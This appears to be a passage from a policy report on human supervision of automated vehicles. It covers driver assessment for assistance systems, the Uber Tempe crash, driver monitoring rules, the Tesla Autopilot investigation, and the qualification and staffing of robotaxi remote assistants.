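Under the European Union's 2023 proposal for new licence rules, drivers should have "sufficient knowledge" of how to use advanced assistance systems and of other vehicle automation. Kharkwal objects that "sufficient" is vague without a supporting standard. This wording also covers only knowledge, which a few multiple-choice questions could test, and doesn't mention taking over control from the automation. Licensing authorities should work from the directive as finally adopted, but they will need observable pass criteria whatever its wording.

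Changing the driving test could change lessons quickly, because Dutch driving schools largely teach what the test covers. In a 2018 survey of 1,047 driving school owners and 272 examiners, only 30% of the owners had planned lessons specifically for assistance systems. Most of the examiners did not know which of these systems the car had during a test.

A driving test is not enough on its own, though. Bazilinskyy and colleagues note that a Dutch test lasts only about 30 minutes, which is too short to show whether someone can stay attentive through a long, monotonous drive. People who already have a licence will also not retake the test when they buy their first automated car, so a check before the automated function first switches on would reach more of the drivers who need it.

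Kharkwal developed an assessment form with CBR examiners. In two mock tests in a 2020 Kia Ceed, many assistance features did not work at low speed. On the motorway, several ran at once, so the examiner could not easily judge them separately. The final form therefore lists seven general behaviours, such as checking the sensors and responding to warnings, which the examiner can score in any car.

The form leaves out unexpected take-over requests because examiners could not stage them safely and realistically on the road. But these requests may be when an unprepared driver is in the most danger, so it would be better to test how drivers respond to them in a simulator or a closed area, as one examiner suggested.

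Kharkwal tested a late version of the form with one examiner and one driver. The driver rated his own response to warnings as highly competent, while the examiner saw a slight lack of readiness. One pair is weak evidence, but the difference is a reason not to let drivers certify themselves.

An assessment should also cover ordinary driving with assistance on, because a candidate could handle the system's buttons perfectly and still change lanes badly. In a field experiment with novice drivers, van den Beukel and colleagues (2021) found that adaptive cruise control could worsen manoeuvres that the driver started, such as lane changes, though it may have improved responses to other people's manoeuvres, such as merging.

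### A sample assessment sheet

The sheet below is for a driver who wants to use a car with both Level 2 and Level 3 functions. It draws on the behaviours that Bazilinskyy et al. and Kharkwal identified, but the thresholds are suggestions that a licensing authority would have to test on ordinary drivers.

The candidate must pass every line, but she can practise and retake any she fails. It is not a fault to look away from the road while the Level 3 function is on. To measure retention, the authority could call back a random sample of successful candidates after six months and retest them on the simulator lines without further teaching.

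| Place and level | Situation | Observable behaviour | Pass criterion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parked car, both | Ten photographs of roads and weather | Says which functions she could use in each | Never accepts an unsuitable scene |
| Parked car, both | The examiner has covered a camera | Inspects the car before setting off | Finds and clears the camera without a prompt |
| Road, both | The examiner asks who must watch the road | Checks the display and answers | Five correct answers out of five, at random moments |
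| Road, both | The candidate needs to cancel the function | Uses the correct control | Succeeds at the first attempt without looking down |
| Road, Level 2 | The car is steering and keeping its distance | Watches the road and corrects the car when necessary | Never looks away for more than two seconds; the examiner never has to intervene |
| Road, Level 2 | A slower vehicle is ahead | Checks mirrors and blind spot, then changes lane | Meets the same standard as in manual driving |
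| Road, Level 3 | Her exit is approaching | Puts other activities away and takes over | Is driving by hand before the exit lane begins |
| Road, Level 3 | The car issues a planned take-over request | Looks ahead and in the mirrors, then takes control | Completes the checks before the car starts its automatic stop, and stays in lane for the next 30 seconds |
| Road, Level 3 | She has just taken over | Confirms the mode and looks for the cause | Says who is driving, and names the cause or says that she cannot see one |
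| Simulator, Level 2 | A stationary lorry appears after a long uneventful drive | Brakes or steers without waiting for the car | Avoids a collision in all three trials |
| Simulator, Level 3 | An unexpected request comes while she is reading | Puts the reading down, looks at the road and takes over | Avoids a collision in all three trials, and never changes lane without looking |

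## Keeping the controller attentive while the system runs

Supervising an automated car requires attention, which can fail within a single trip. A driver can therefore pass a driving assessment in the morning and be unable to supervise her car that afternoon, even though she is sober, well and remembers everything she learned.

People notice less the longer they watch, which is called vigilance decline. Bainbridge's half-hour limit on watching a quiet display is an example. A complacent driver, by contrast, checks the system less than she should because it has seldom failed, and she may do this from the first minute of a trip if her earlier trips went well. A break helps with vigilance decline but probably does little for complacency, since it doesn't change how much she trusts the car.

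Controllers become more complacent as systems become more reliable. *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), a crash report by the US National Transportation Safety Board, cites research showing that people are worse at detecting failures when a system rarely fails. Researchers have found complacency in air traffic control and in the grounding of a passenger ship.

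Experience misleads drivers about how safe an assisted car is. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a driver has made 500 assisted trips without a dangerous error. At the usual 95% confidence level, her record is still consistent with an error rate as high as one in 167 trips, but to her it feels like proof that the car is safe. If the true rate is one in 1,000 trips and she makes 500 trips a year, she will encounter an error about once every two years, and she will see no benefit from watching in between. A million drivers like her would encounter 500,000 errors a year.

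### The Tempe crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an automated test car killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber's Advanced Technologies Group had fitted the car, a Volvo, with its own driving system. Uber employed an operator to sit in the driver's seat, watch the road and take over in an emergency. The NTSB reconstructed what the operator and the car did.

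| Time before impact | The car | The operator |
|---|---|---|
| 39 minutes | Enters the public road | Is already streaming a television show on her phone |
| 6 s | Drives at about 71 km/h | Looks down towards the phone |
| 5.6 s | Detects the pedestrian about 107 m away and classifies her as a vehicle | Is looking down |
| 5.2 to 1.5 s | Reclassifies her repeatedly as a vehicle, a bicycle or an unknown object | Is looking down |
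| 1.2 s | Registers an emergency and holds back its braking for one second | Looks up about a second before impact |
| 0.2 s | Sounds an alert and plans a gradual slowdown | Has her eyes on the road |
| 0.02 s | Is travelling at 63 km/h | Begins to steer |

Each time the software reclassified the pedestrian, it discarded the record of where she had been, so it could not work out that she was crossing. Uber had also not designed it to expect people to cross outside crosswalks. The one-second delay in braking was meant to stop false alarms from causing violent manoeuvres, and the car did not alert the operator during that second. Uber had switched off Volvo's emergency braking, partly because its radar and Volvo's could interfere with each other. The operator was the main defence in an emergency like this one.

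The operator had the knowledge the job required but was not paying attention. She had completed a three-week course that prepared operators for pedestrians crossing away from crosswalks, and had driven the route 73 times in automated mode. Uber had given her a performance award a few months earlier. The NTSB ruled out her licence, her experience and her knowledge of the system as factors in the crash, and found no evidence of fatigue.

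During the 31.5 minutes when the car was moving on public roads, the operator spent 34% of the time looking down towards where she had put her phone. Her longest look lasted 26.5 seconds and happened one lap before the crash, on the same stretch of road. The NTSB estimated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to see the pedestrian and start to respond, and would probably have avoided the crash or made it less severe.

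The NTSB called the operator's distraction a typical effect of complacency. Vigilance decline explains less of it, because she had started the show before she reached the public road. One crash cannot establish how common such behaviour was, and people watch television at work for reasons other than trust in a machine. But although Uber rarely checked, it caught 18 operators breaking its phone rules between April 2017 and February 2018. It retrained nine and dismissed the other nine.

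Until autumn 2017, Uber put two people in each car. The second sat in the passenger seat and logged unusual events on a laptop. Uber then gave both jobs to one person, with a tablet to make logging easier, which allowed it to run more cars. Other companies, such as GM's Cruise, used two people, according to Fortune (2019). The NTSB concluded that the change gave the remaining operator more to do and removed someone who could have spotted a hazard. A colleague in the next seat would also have reminded her of her duties, and she would have been very unlikely to stream a show with someone beside her.

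Uber could have found out what she was doing, because a camera faced her throughout the drive. But supervisors seldom reviewed the recordings, and investigators found no evidence that anyone had looked at hers. The group had no safety division, no manager responsible solely for safety and no formal safety plan.

The NTSB found that the probable cause was the operator's failure to monitor the road and the system. It listed Uber's inadequate risk assessment, ineffective oversight and lack of measures against complacency as contributing factors, and attributed all three to an inadequate safety culture. It also cited the pedestrian's crossing and Arizona's weak oversight of testing. Legal blame was for the courts to decide. The case matters for setting requirements because Uber specified constant attention and trained people to provide it, but had no working method of checking that they did.

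### What a car can detect about its driver

A driver monitoring system uses indirect signals to check whether the driver is paying attention during the trip, and warns the driver when they seem inattentive.

| Signal | How the car obtains it | What it can show | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steering torque | A sensor measures the twisting force on the steering | Something is applying force to the wheel | Where the driver is looking; a light grip may not register, and a weight can imitate a hand |
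| Head pose | A camera estimates which way the face is pointing | The driver has turned away or slumped | Eyes that drop to a phone while the head stays up |
| Gaze | A camera tracks the eyes | The driver is looking at the road, a mirror or a screen | Whether she is taking in what she sees |

Older European rules only required cars to check that the driver was holding the wheel. In *New Driver Monitoring Requirements for Assisted Driving*, a briefing for the European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), Mütze (2024) notes that drivers can easily trick this check. He considers cameras a significant improvement but notes doubts about whether they work for every kind of driver in all conditions. The ETSC also asked regulators not to treat the dashboard as an area relevant to driving, because many cars display driving information on the same screen as music and apps. If the dashboard had counted,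 a driver could have spent ten seconds choosing a song without getting a warning.

Even a perfect gaze camera measures only where the eyes are pointing, so it cannot show whether a driver understands what the car is doing. Suppose a driver is looking straight ahead when her car slows behind a lorry. She assumes that the cruise control has detected the lorry, but the car has slowed because the road goes uphill. *Application of SOTIF for the assessment of HMIs* (van der Ploeg, Subraveti and colleagues, 2025), a Dutch study of mode confusion, uses a similar example of a driver who misreads a system's behaviour.

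Van der Ploeg and colleagues also compare ways to measure such confusion. Questionnaires can reveal a driver's mental model, but drivers may misread the questions or misjudge themselves. Slow reactions can be a sign of confusion or tiredness. Eye tracking provides data on attention, but the equipment can disturb natural behaviour. They therefore favour combining methods. This is practical in a test programme, but drivers cannot keep answering questionnaires during everyday driving.

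A car could get somewhat closer to measuring the driver's understanding by comparing her gaze with the traffic. If a van is merging from the right and she never looks at it, she probably does not know it is there, even if she has been facing forwards. This would still be an inference about what she has noticed. UNECE's *UN Regulation No 171* (2024), the United Nations rules for approving Level 2 systems, acknowledges that monitoring systems cannot directly assess "cognitive disengagement", meaning that the driver is thinking about something else.

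### From warning to lockout

Monitoring systems usually respond in steps, first with a message, then with a sound or a more insistent message, and finally with an action by the car itself. The table compares the older European rules with the draft of Regulation No. 171 that Mütze described in January 2024. Carmakers should take the exact times from the current text.

| Rules | First warning | Stronger warning | If the driver still does not respond |
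|---|---|---|---|
| Older rules, hands off the wheel | Within 15 s | Within 30 s | The system switches off after another 30 s |
| Draft Regulation No. 171, hands off the wheel | After 5 s, or 10 s if her eyes are on the road | 10 s later | The car stops |
| Draft Regulation No. 171, eyes off the road | After 5 s | 3 s later | The car stops |

Under the older rules, a car could travel two kilometres at 120 km/h with nobody holding the wheel. The last step under those rules was to switch off the steering, which is dangerous if the driver has not responded because she is unconscious. Bringing the car to a stop is much safer.

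The Tempe crash shows how much the time limit matters, although these rules did not apply to the test car. The operator looked down six seconds before impact, so a five-second limit would have triggered a warning with one second left. That would have been too late to prevent the collision, because the car needed about 21 metres to stop at the braking rate police measured there, and it covered that distance in 1.1 seconds. A limit of 3.5 seconds, which the EU's separate distraction rules set for speeds above 50 km/h, would have left her about 1.4 seconds to look up, understand the scene and start braking. A two-second limit would have left her 2.9 seconds.

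Mütze argues for warning drivers after they have looked away from the road for two seconds. He cites a 2006 study of everyday driving in which glances longer than that at least doubled the risk of a crash or near-crash. This limit would probably produce more warnings, including some for drivers who are looking at something relevant, and people learn to ignore an alarm that is often wrong.

A limit on the length of a single glance also misses a driver who keeps looking away briefly. In the three minutes before the crash, the Tempe operator looked down 23 times, and 16 of those looks lasted less than three seconds. A better system would add up the time spent looking away and, after repeated warnings, lock the driver out of automated driving for the rest of the trip. Lockout may matter more than the exact warning time. A system that ended automated driving after the operator's 26.5-second look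 would have done so more than 23 minutes before the crash.

### The Autopilot investigation and recall

The largest body of evidence on inattentive supervision of publicly sold cars comes from a US investigation of Tesla's Autopilot. NHTSA, the road safety regulator, opened it in August 2021 after eleven incidents involving Teslas and stationary emergency vehicles. The agency reviewed 956 crashes before closing the case in April 2024 (*Autopilot System Driver Controls*, 2024). It set aside 489 of them, mostly because the data were inadequate, another vehicle was at fault or Autopilot was not in use.

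The other 467 fell into three groups. In 211, the front of the Tesla hit a vehicle or obstacle that an attentive driver would have had time to respond to. In 145, the car left the road where grip was poor, such as on a wet surface. In the remaining 111, the driver had switched off the automatic steering by accident and the car ran off the road. NHTSA found that cruise control stayed on, so the car kept its speed while nobody steered. This is mode confusion, and the driver has very little time to correct it. Of the 55 such crashes NHTSA examined in detail, 43 happened within five seconds of the switch-off.

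NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) gives the time for which hazards were visible in 109 of the frontal crashes.

| Time for which an attentive driver could have seen the hazard | Crashes |
|---|---|
| 10 seconds or more | 19 |
| 5 to 10 seconds | 40 |
| 2 to 5 seconds | 42 |
| Less than 2 seconds | 8 |

In more than half of these crashes, the driver had at least five seconds to react. Yet in 82% of the 135 incidents for which NHTSA could identify the driver's response, the driver did not brake at all or braked less than a second before impact. These drivers had satisfied Tesla's checks on their engagement. A check that people can pass while failing to notice a lorry for ten seconds does not measure their capacity to notice hazards and respond to them.

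NHTSA blamed Tesla as well as the drivers. It concluded that Tesla had combined weak checks on drivers' attention with a system that encouraged trust, leaving a "critical safety gap" between what drivers expected of Autopilot and what it could do. Autopilot's steering also resisted drivers' adjustments and then switched off. The rival systems NHTSA tested let the driver steer and then resumed assisting.

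In December 2023, Tesla recalled about 2.03 million cars in the United States, though it said it disagreed with NHTSA's analysis. A software update made visual alerts more prominent and made Autosteer simpler to switch on and off. It also added checks for drivers using Autosteer away from motorways or approaching traffic lights, and suspended drivers from using it if they repeatedly failed to show that they were paying attention. The exact changes depended on the car's hardware.

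NHTSA opened a review of this remedy on the same day it closed the investigation. NHTSA's *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024) lists 20 crashes involving cars covered by the recall. The agency was concerned because of crashes after the update and its own preliminary tests. Tesla had also said that owners had to opt in to part of the remedy and could easily reverse it, but a safeguard against inattention should not depend on the driver choosing to keep it.

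NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2025) shows that 2,002,587 of the recalled cars (98.6%) had received the update by July 2025. That is an excellent rate for a recall, but it doesn't measure whether drivers now watch the road.

### Does monitoring work, and does partial automation prevent crashes?

Drivers can learn to satisfy a reminder without paying attention. The Tesla user who rested both hands under the wheel and jiggled it at each prompt had learned what movement the sensor would register. His account comes from a single interview, but the Autopilot crashes are stronger evidence of the same problem because those drivers met the criteria and still reacted late or not at all.

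Field studies also suggest that people become less attentive as they get used to assistance. Mütze cites research by Dunn and colleagues (2021), who found that experienced users were almost twice as likely to drive distracted with the systems on as when driving manually. Reagan and colleagues (2021) found that drivers were more likely to take both hands off the wheel or handle a phone the longer they had used the systems.

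Monitoring may still help. Drivers in these studies might have been less attentive without reminders, and the crash files leave out everyone who heard a warning, looked up and braked in time. A carmaker could measure the benefit by randomly assigning different warning times to thousands of cars and comparing, over several months, how long drivers look away.

It is equally hard to say whether partial automation reduces crashes. Tesla publishes the miles driven per crash with and without Autopilot, but it usually counts only crashes in which airbags or similar devices deployed. NHTSA notes that airbags deployed in only 18% of police-reported crashes in 2021, and that Tesla does not learn of every severe crash, because a car may lose its antenna or have no mobile signal. The agency therefore declined to rely on a simple comparison of rates. Drivers also use Autopilot mostly on motorways, which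 have fewer crashes per mile than other roads. A fair comparison would need the same kinds of driver, car and road, with the system on and off.

Mütze wrote in 2024 that it was still unclear whether systems that continuously control speed and steering improve safety, and the Autopilot files do not resolve this. Automatic emergency braking should be judged separately because drivers do not have to supervise it for hours.

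### Supervised driving in Europe and the United States

Under Regulation No. 171, which took effect in September 2024, the driver is responsible at all times and carmakers must design against foreseeable misuse. UNECE also expects carmakers to provide educational material, but acknowledges that neither the regulation nor an approval authority can guarantee that drivers read and understand it.

Regulators have since moved towards letting the car do more. In January 2026, a UN working party endorsed amendments that allow a car to start manoeuvres such as overtaking without the driver's confirmation. According to ETSC's *UN endorsement of new assisted driving rules* (2026), drivers could take their hands off the wheel only on motorways. The working party sent the amendments for a vote in June 2026. GlobalAutoRegs records that Norway welcomed the better driver monitoring but warned that the changes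 might bring these systems too close to automated driving. Another proposal, from April 2026, would extend hands-off driving to "highway-like" roads at up to 130 km/h.

The ETSC objects that drivers will pay less attention as the car does more, while remaining fully responsible for it. The objection is convincing, and hands-off driving adds two practical problems. The car can no longer use steering torque to monitor the driver and has to depend on cameras, and the driver has to find the wheel before she can steer. Better cameras make up for some of this, but they cannot detect whether she is thinking about the road.

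In the United States, Tesla sells Full Self-Driving (Supervised) as a Level 2 system, which regulators oversee largely after cars are on the road. Carmakers have to report crashes to NHTSA, which can investigate and order recalls. In Europe, carmakers need approval before they can sell such systems, but the EU has no central body that monitors crashes involving them, so the ETSC wants a European agency with a role similar to NHTSA's.

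NHTSA's investigation *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) covers an estimated 2.4 million Teslas and nine crashes. The suspected defect is that the system fails to detect when poor visibility has degraded it, and so does not properly warn the supervising driver. NHTSA closed the preliminary stage in March 2026 and, according to Electrek, moved the case to an engineering analysis, the step that typically comes before a recall. A gaze camera would be of limited help, because a driver who is watching the road closely may still not know that poor visibility has degraded the system.

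### Choosing a safeguard

Shorter shifts can reduce vigilance decline. Before the Tempe crash, Uber let operators drive for up to ten hours. Afterwards it limited them to four hours in the driver's seat per shift, with a break after two. This is better, but two hours is still four times Bainbridge's half-hour limit, and the crash happened only 39 minutes after the car reached a public road. Having two qualified operators swap seats every half hour would fit the evidence better.

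A second operator also helps prevent complacency, because each can see whether the other is watching. Uber went back to two people when it resumed testing, and added a camera that sounds a chime and alerts a supervisor when the person in the driver's seat looks away for several seconds. The NTSB said these changes had begun to address the oversight failures. The cost of a second operator is reasonable for a test fleet, but private motorists cannot be expected to travel with one.

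Active tasks can keep a driver involved if they are part of driving. The Uber operator's task of logging events on a tablet made her look away from the road. Steering together with the car, or checking the mirrors and confirming each lane change, keeps the driver's eyes and hands where she will need them. The amendments to Regulation No. 171 remove some of these tasks. Carmakers could still keep them, but a driver who bought the system for comfort may prefer a competitor's system that gives her less to do.

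Stricter lockout suits private cars because it needs no extra staff. It should respond to the total time a driver spends looking away, and the driver should not be able to turn it off. A driver who loses the function still has a licence and can drive by hand. Some people will try to cheat, and lockout cannot detect a driver who stares at the road while thinking about something else.

The remaining option is to stop relying on human supervision for hazards that unfold in seconds. Volvo simulated 20 versions of the Tempe crash with its own emergency braking switched on. Without any action by the driver, the car avoided the pedestrian in 17 and hit her at less than 16 km/h in the other three. The simulation assumed ideal sensors, but a British test centre, Thatcham Research, re-created the crash on a closed course and found that the standard car either avoided the dummy or slowed sharply before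 hitting it. Uber had replaced this braking with a human driver and did not check whether the driver was paying attention. Where no automatic response is good enough, the carmaker should restrict the function to roads and speeds at which a late reaction is survivable, or leave it out of the car.

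## Qualifying remote operators and setting how many vehicles each serves

Driverless taxis still get help from people in offices, possibly on another continent, who see the street through the car's cameras. In February 2026 Edward Markey, a Democratic senator from Massachusetts, asked seven American companies who these people are and what they can do. The published replies open with Interiano's *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* (2026), a letter from a company that runs driverless lorries. They also include letters from Waymo and Tesla. The replies are the fullest public account of this work, but they are the companies' own descriptions, and outsiders have checked little of them.

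### Monitoring, assisting and driving

Remote assistants advise a car, remote drivers drive it, and remote monitors watch a whole fleet for cars in trouble. The requirements for each role follow from what the person has to do and how quickly.

| Requirement | Monitoring | Assistance | Driving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local traffic law | Enough to spot a car that is breaking it | The rules that bear on the car's question | Everything a driver on that road needs |
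| System limits | What could stop many cars at once | Why the car is asking, and what it will do with the answer | Which safety functions stay on |
| View of the scene | A map and alerts, with video when needed | Video from all sides, including the moments before the request | Continuous video and sound |
| Link | A delay of a few seconds is tolerable | A delay of under a second is tolerable if the car can check the advice | A delay of 0.3 seconds may be dangerous |
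| Authority | Withdraw cars from an area | Stop the car and keep it stopped | Stop the car, and refuse to drive on a poor picture |

The 0.3-second figure comes from Neumeier and colleagues (2019), cited in *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026), a report by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey on the companies' replies. The danger depends heavily on speed, since a car covers 4.2 metres in 0.3 seconds at 50 km/h but only 1.3 metres at 16 km/h. The report found no research or federal standard that sets a safe delay for remote assistance.

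Job titles are a poor guide to which requirements apply. Tesla calls its remote staff assistance operators, but it explained in its letter that they can take direct control of a car as a last resort. They can take over only when the car is moving at 2 mph (3 km/h) or less, and can then drive it at up to 10 mph (16 km/h). They need a remote driver's skills to do this, even if they use them only once a month. The speed cap is sensible because it limits the effect of signal delay and the harm from a mistake.

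Waymo has a tool that is harder to classify. It lets a specially trained employee prompt a stopped car to creep forward at 2 mph, at fixed steering angles, to get out of a lane on a fast road. Waymo told Markey that it does not use remote driving and that nobody had used this tool outside training, as Reuters' *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026) also reported. But someone who decides when a car moves and at what angle is doing at least part of the driving, and should probably have to qualify for it.

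All seven companies assured Markey that their cars would reject unsafe advice, but a Waymo car passed a school bus that had its stop sign out after relying on incorrect information from a remote assistant. Markey's office cites an NTSB investigation for this incident, and asks whether the assistant had an American licence and whether a slow link had delivered an old picture. A slow link is unlikely to explain the error, since a bus keeps its sign out for much longer than a fraction of a second. Not knowing the law is a more plausible explanation, but an assistant who knew the rule could also have missed the sign on a screen.

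The case exposes a weakness in the assurance. A car can reject a suggested path that a cyclist is blocking because it can detect the cyclist. But when it cannot detect whether a bus is loading children and refers the question to a remote assistant, it cannot check her answer. The assistant is the last safeguard for such questions, so she needs to know the local rule and have an "I can't tell" button that keeps the car where it is.

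### California's rules of April 2026

California adopted new rules for driverless vehicles on 28 April 2026 and is phasing them in, according to California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). The order itself separates remote drivers from remote assistants. California DMV sets these conditions for companies that test driverless vehicles:

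| Subject | Remote driver | Remote assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Permit | A personal permit from the DMV | No personal permit |
| Licence | Valid for the previous three years, and right for the type of vehicle | Valid |
| Driving record | The same limits as for test drivers | No specific limits |
| Training | Lessons and an assessment on the driving system, the tools and when to escalate | The same |
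| Certification | For each type of driving task | For each type of request |
| Fatigue | The company describes the risks and how it will reduce them | No equivalent rule |
| Staffing | The company describes how it assigns people | The company describes how it decides how many people must be available |
| Power to act | Immobilise the car, or stop it in its path and keep it stopped | The same |

Both must also follow the instructions of police and other first responders. The extra rules for test drivers of heavy lorries also cover remote drivers. When a lorry has to leave its planned route, whoever chooses the new route must not rely on an ordinary map application alone, because it will not show which roads are legal for that vehicle. This is a good example of a knowledge requirement derived from the task.

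The order's best idea is to certify operators by type of request. A person who can judge whether a passenger has left a bag on the seat may not be able to help at a crash scene. Companies must keep a current list of which requests each operator can answer. They must also continuously monitor the link between operator and vehicle and have a backup network. California sets no maximum delay for the link, but companies must report the average and longest delays, along with the tests that show the operation can handle them.

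The order requires a remote assistant to have "a valid driver's license" but does not say that an American state must have issued it. A licence is also not quite the right test. According to Markey's office, Motional, another robotaxi company, employs a few assistants who cannot get a licence because of a physical disability. They may be excellent at reading a junction on a screen. A written and video test on the traffic law of each city the assistant serves would exclude fewer capable people. It would also identify licensed drivers from elsewhere, such as Manila or Michigan, who have never studied San Francisco's rules.

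The omission of fatigue is stranger, because assistants handle far more of the remote work than drivers do. Aurora's assistants work 12-hour shifts, by day or by night. Those at May Mobility, a shuttle company in Michigan, work 7 hours and 45 minutes, with a ten-minute break after every 75 minutes of work. Bainbridge's half-hour limit on watching a quiet display applies to anyone who monitors a fleet between requests, though not directly to people who only answer requests as they arrive. Companies log every session, so they could compare error rates in the second hour of a shift with those in the eleventh and set shift lengths accordingly.

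Since July 2026, companies that apply for or renew a permit to test light driverless vehicles must certify that a person who knows the car's situation will answer an emergency official's call within 30 seconds. They must also direct their cars out of an emergency zone within two minutes of a message. The rules for remote assistants set no such limit on how long a car may wait for an assistant to respond.

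### Germany and Texas

Germany puts more weight on formal qualifications. Its 2021 law on autonomous driving created the post of technical supervisor, who can deactivate a driverless vehicle and approve a manoeuvre it proposes. The role is similar to that of California's remote assistant. The ordinance that followed in 2022 required supervisors to have an engineering degree or a technician's qualification in a relevant field, a driving licence, and training from the manufacturer.

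An engineer can better judge whether a warning about the brakes matters. But a degree in mechanical engineering is no evidence that someone can tell from a video whether a police officer is waving the car on or telling it to stop. Requiring the degree also makes it expensive to keep a large reserve of staff. California's task-by-task assessment tests more of the skills that most requests need, provided the company carries it out well.

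Texas relies more on the company. Its 2025 law concentrates on the vehicle and its operator, and leaves the company to decide most of what its remote staff must know. A business needs state authorisation to run driverless vehicles commercially, and must certify that they can obey traffic law and reach a minimal risk condition if the driving system fails. The state began enforcing this in 2026. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act also provides for licensing the operating company. The German and Texan rules are both new, so a company should check the current texts before it hires anyone.

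### What Waymo's 70 assistants are

Waymo has about 70 remote assistants on duty worldwide at any given time, according to its letter of 17 February 2026. This figure does not include assistants who are off duty. *Advice, not control* (2026), a public statement by Waymo, repeats the figure and gives a fleet size of 3,000 cars. That makes about 43 cars for each assistant on duty, although some of the cars are always parked or charging.

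The workforce must be several times larger than the 70 people on duty, because covering all 168 hours of a week takes 11,760 hours of work, or 294 people at 40 hours each, before holidays and sickness. The figure of 70 is also dated, as Waymo served six American cities when it wrote to Markey and 15 by September, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo's driverless ride-share cars to start offering services in Singapore in 2028*.

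About half the assistants work in the United States and half in two cities in the Philippines. Those in the Philippines need a Philippine driving licence, a clean record, upper-intermediate English and training in local American road rules. A senior team, based entirely in the United States, deals with collisions, police and other complicated events. Every assistant recertifies every six months. If an assistant makes a mistake, Waymo immediately suspends their certification until they have had more training. In 2025 the certification body TÜV SÜD audited the programme and visited one of the centres. Waymo offered more evidence than most of the other companies, but an audit of training and procedures does not measure how often the assistants are right.

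When a Waymo car sends a question, the next available remote assistant with the right certification answers it, and the exchange usually lasts seconds. Assistants do not watch particular cars. Waymo says its cars resolve the vast majority of their questions themselves before an assistant answers.

### The dispute over overseas staff

Markey's office objects to the Philippine centres because they lengthen the delay, lie outside American law and employ people without American licences. Buddy Carter, a Republican congressman, has also raised concerns, so the dispute is not purely partisan.

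The argument about delay is weak. Waymo reports a median one-way delay of 250 milliseconds for its assistants abroad and 150 for those in the United States. Markey's office calls the delay abroad significantly higher, which is true as a ratio, but the extra tenth of a second matters little when an assistant takes several seconds to look and reply, though it would matter a great deal for remote driving. The worst delays are more important than the median, and Waymo gave no figure for them. May Mobility's worst delay was 500 milliseconds and Zoox's was 333.

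The security argument is stronger, and Waymo has only partly answered it. Missy Cummings, who directs George Mason University's Autonomy and Robotics Center, objects to remote staff seeing live footage of Washington, where Waymo wants to operate. In Colorado Politics' *What happens when robotaxis meet motorcades in DC?* (2026), Waymo replied that its car stays in control and can refuse guidance. This addresses the fear that somebody will hijack a car, but not the fear that somebody will watch a motorcade through its cameras. Companies could address the second fear by sending requests from sensitive areas only to vetted staff in the same country.

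Employing staff abroad can also make the service safer. When it is 2 a.m. in San Francisco in summer, it is 5 p.m. in the Philippines, so an assistant there is likely to be more alert than a colleague on a night shift in Arizona. Having separate centres also helps keep the service running if one loses power. The evidence so far suggests that an assistant's location matters less than whether she knows the traffic law where the vehicle is driving, which a regulator can test anywhere.

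### Why the companies withhold intervention rates

All seven companies refused to tell Markey how often their cars need help. Waymo called the rate a trade secret and argued that a raw count of requests is not material, because the car resolves most of them alone. May Mobility objected that companies count differently, so comparisons could mislead.

These are fair objections to a raw count, but a common definition would address most of them. Companies could report how many requests a person answered per vehicle-hour, the share of those requests for which the car stood still until the answer came, and how long the slowest 1% took to answer. They could give the figures to a regulator in confidence. In March, the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey (2026) announced that he had asked NHTSA to investigate and was working on legislation.

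An outsider also cannot work out the request rate from the number of staff, because staffing sets only an upper limit, which depends on how long each request takes. If a request takes 40 seconds, 70 people working without a pause can answer 6,300 an hour, or 2.1 for each of 3,000 cars. If it takes ten seconds, they can answer 8.4 an hour for each car.

California now collects some related data. Companies must report each "vehicle immobilisation", including how long it lasted, whether the car blocked an emergency vehicle and whether several cars stopped at once, according to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026). But the definition covers only cars that somebody had to retrieve or drive away. It excludes a car that blocks a lane for twenty minutes while waiting for a remote assistant's answer and then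 moves on, so the data omit the delays that indicate a company has too few assistants.

### How many assistants a fleet needs

The average number of busy assistants is the number of cars times the requests per car per hour times the seconds per request, divided by 3,600. The request rates and handling times below are invented because no company has published its figures.

| Situation | Cars | Requests per car per hour | Seconds per request | Assistants busy |
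|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary day | 3,000 | 0.5 | 40 | 17 |
| Disruption in one city | 829 in the city | 6 | 60 | 83 |
| | 2,171 elsewhere | 0.5 | 40 | 12 |
| Disruption everywhere | 3,000 | 6 | 60 | 300 |

Seventeen is an average, so a company that employed exactly 17 assistants would often keep cars waiting. If requests arrive independently, the number under way at any moment follows a Poisson distribution with a standard deviation of about four. Thirty or more requests would be under way at once only about 0.2% of the time, so 30 assistants would be plenty on an ordinary day and 70 would seem excessive.

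The calculation fails when one event makes many cars request help at once. With a disruption in one city, the fleet needs 95 assistants and has 70. Suppose 12 of them serve the other cities, leaving 58 who each answer one request a minute. If a car drives for ten minutes between requests and stands still until it gets an answer, about 580 of the 829 cars are moving at any moment. The other 250 or so are stationary, each for a little over four minutes. Those cars block other traffic, including one another, which may lead to more requests.

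Certification makes the shortage worse. If only 30 of the 70 operators are certified to answer questions about failed traffic lights, the other 40 can take over the easy requests but cannot shorten the queue for those questions. A company has to do the staffing calculation separately for each type of request.

### The San Francisco power outage

On 20 December 2025, a power cut turned off traffic lights across much of San Francisco. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask a remote assistant to confirm that it is safe to go. Waymo reported in *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. So many requests arrived close together that a backlog built up, and the slow responses added to the congestion.

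Waymo later told the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates its passenger service, that 829 of its cars had operated in the affected area at some point between noon and 11 p.m., and that a car requesting help with a dark signal waits until an assistant has handled the request. So although cars may resolve most requests without an assistant, as the letter to Markey indicated, they do not resolve the kind that a power cut produces.

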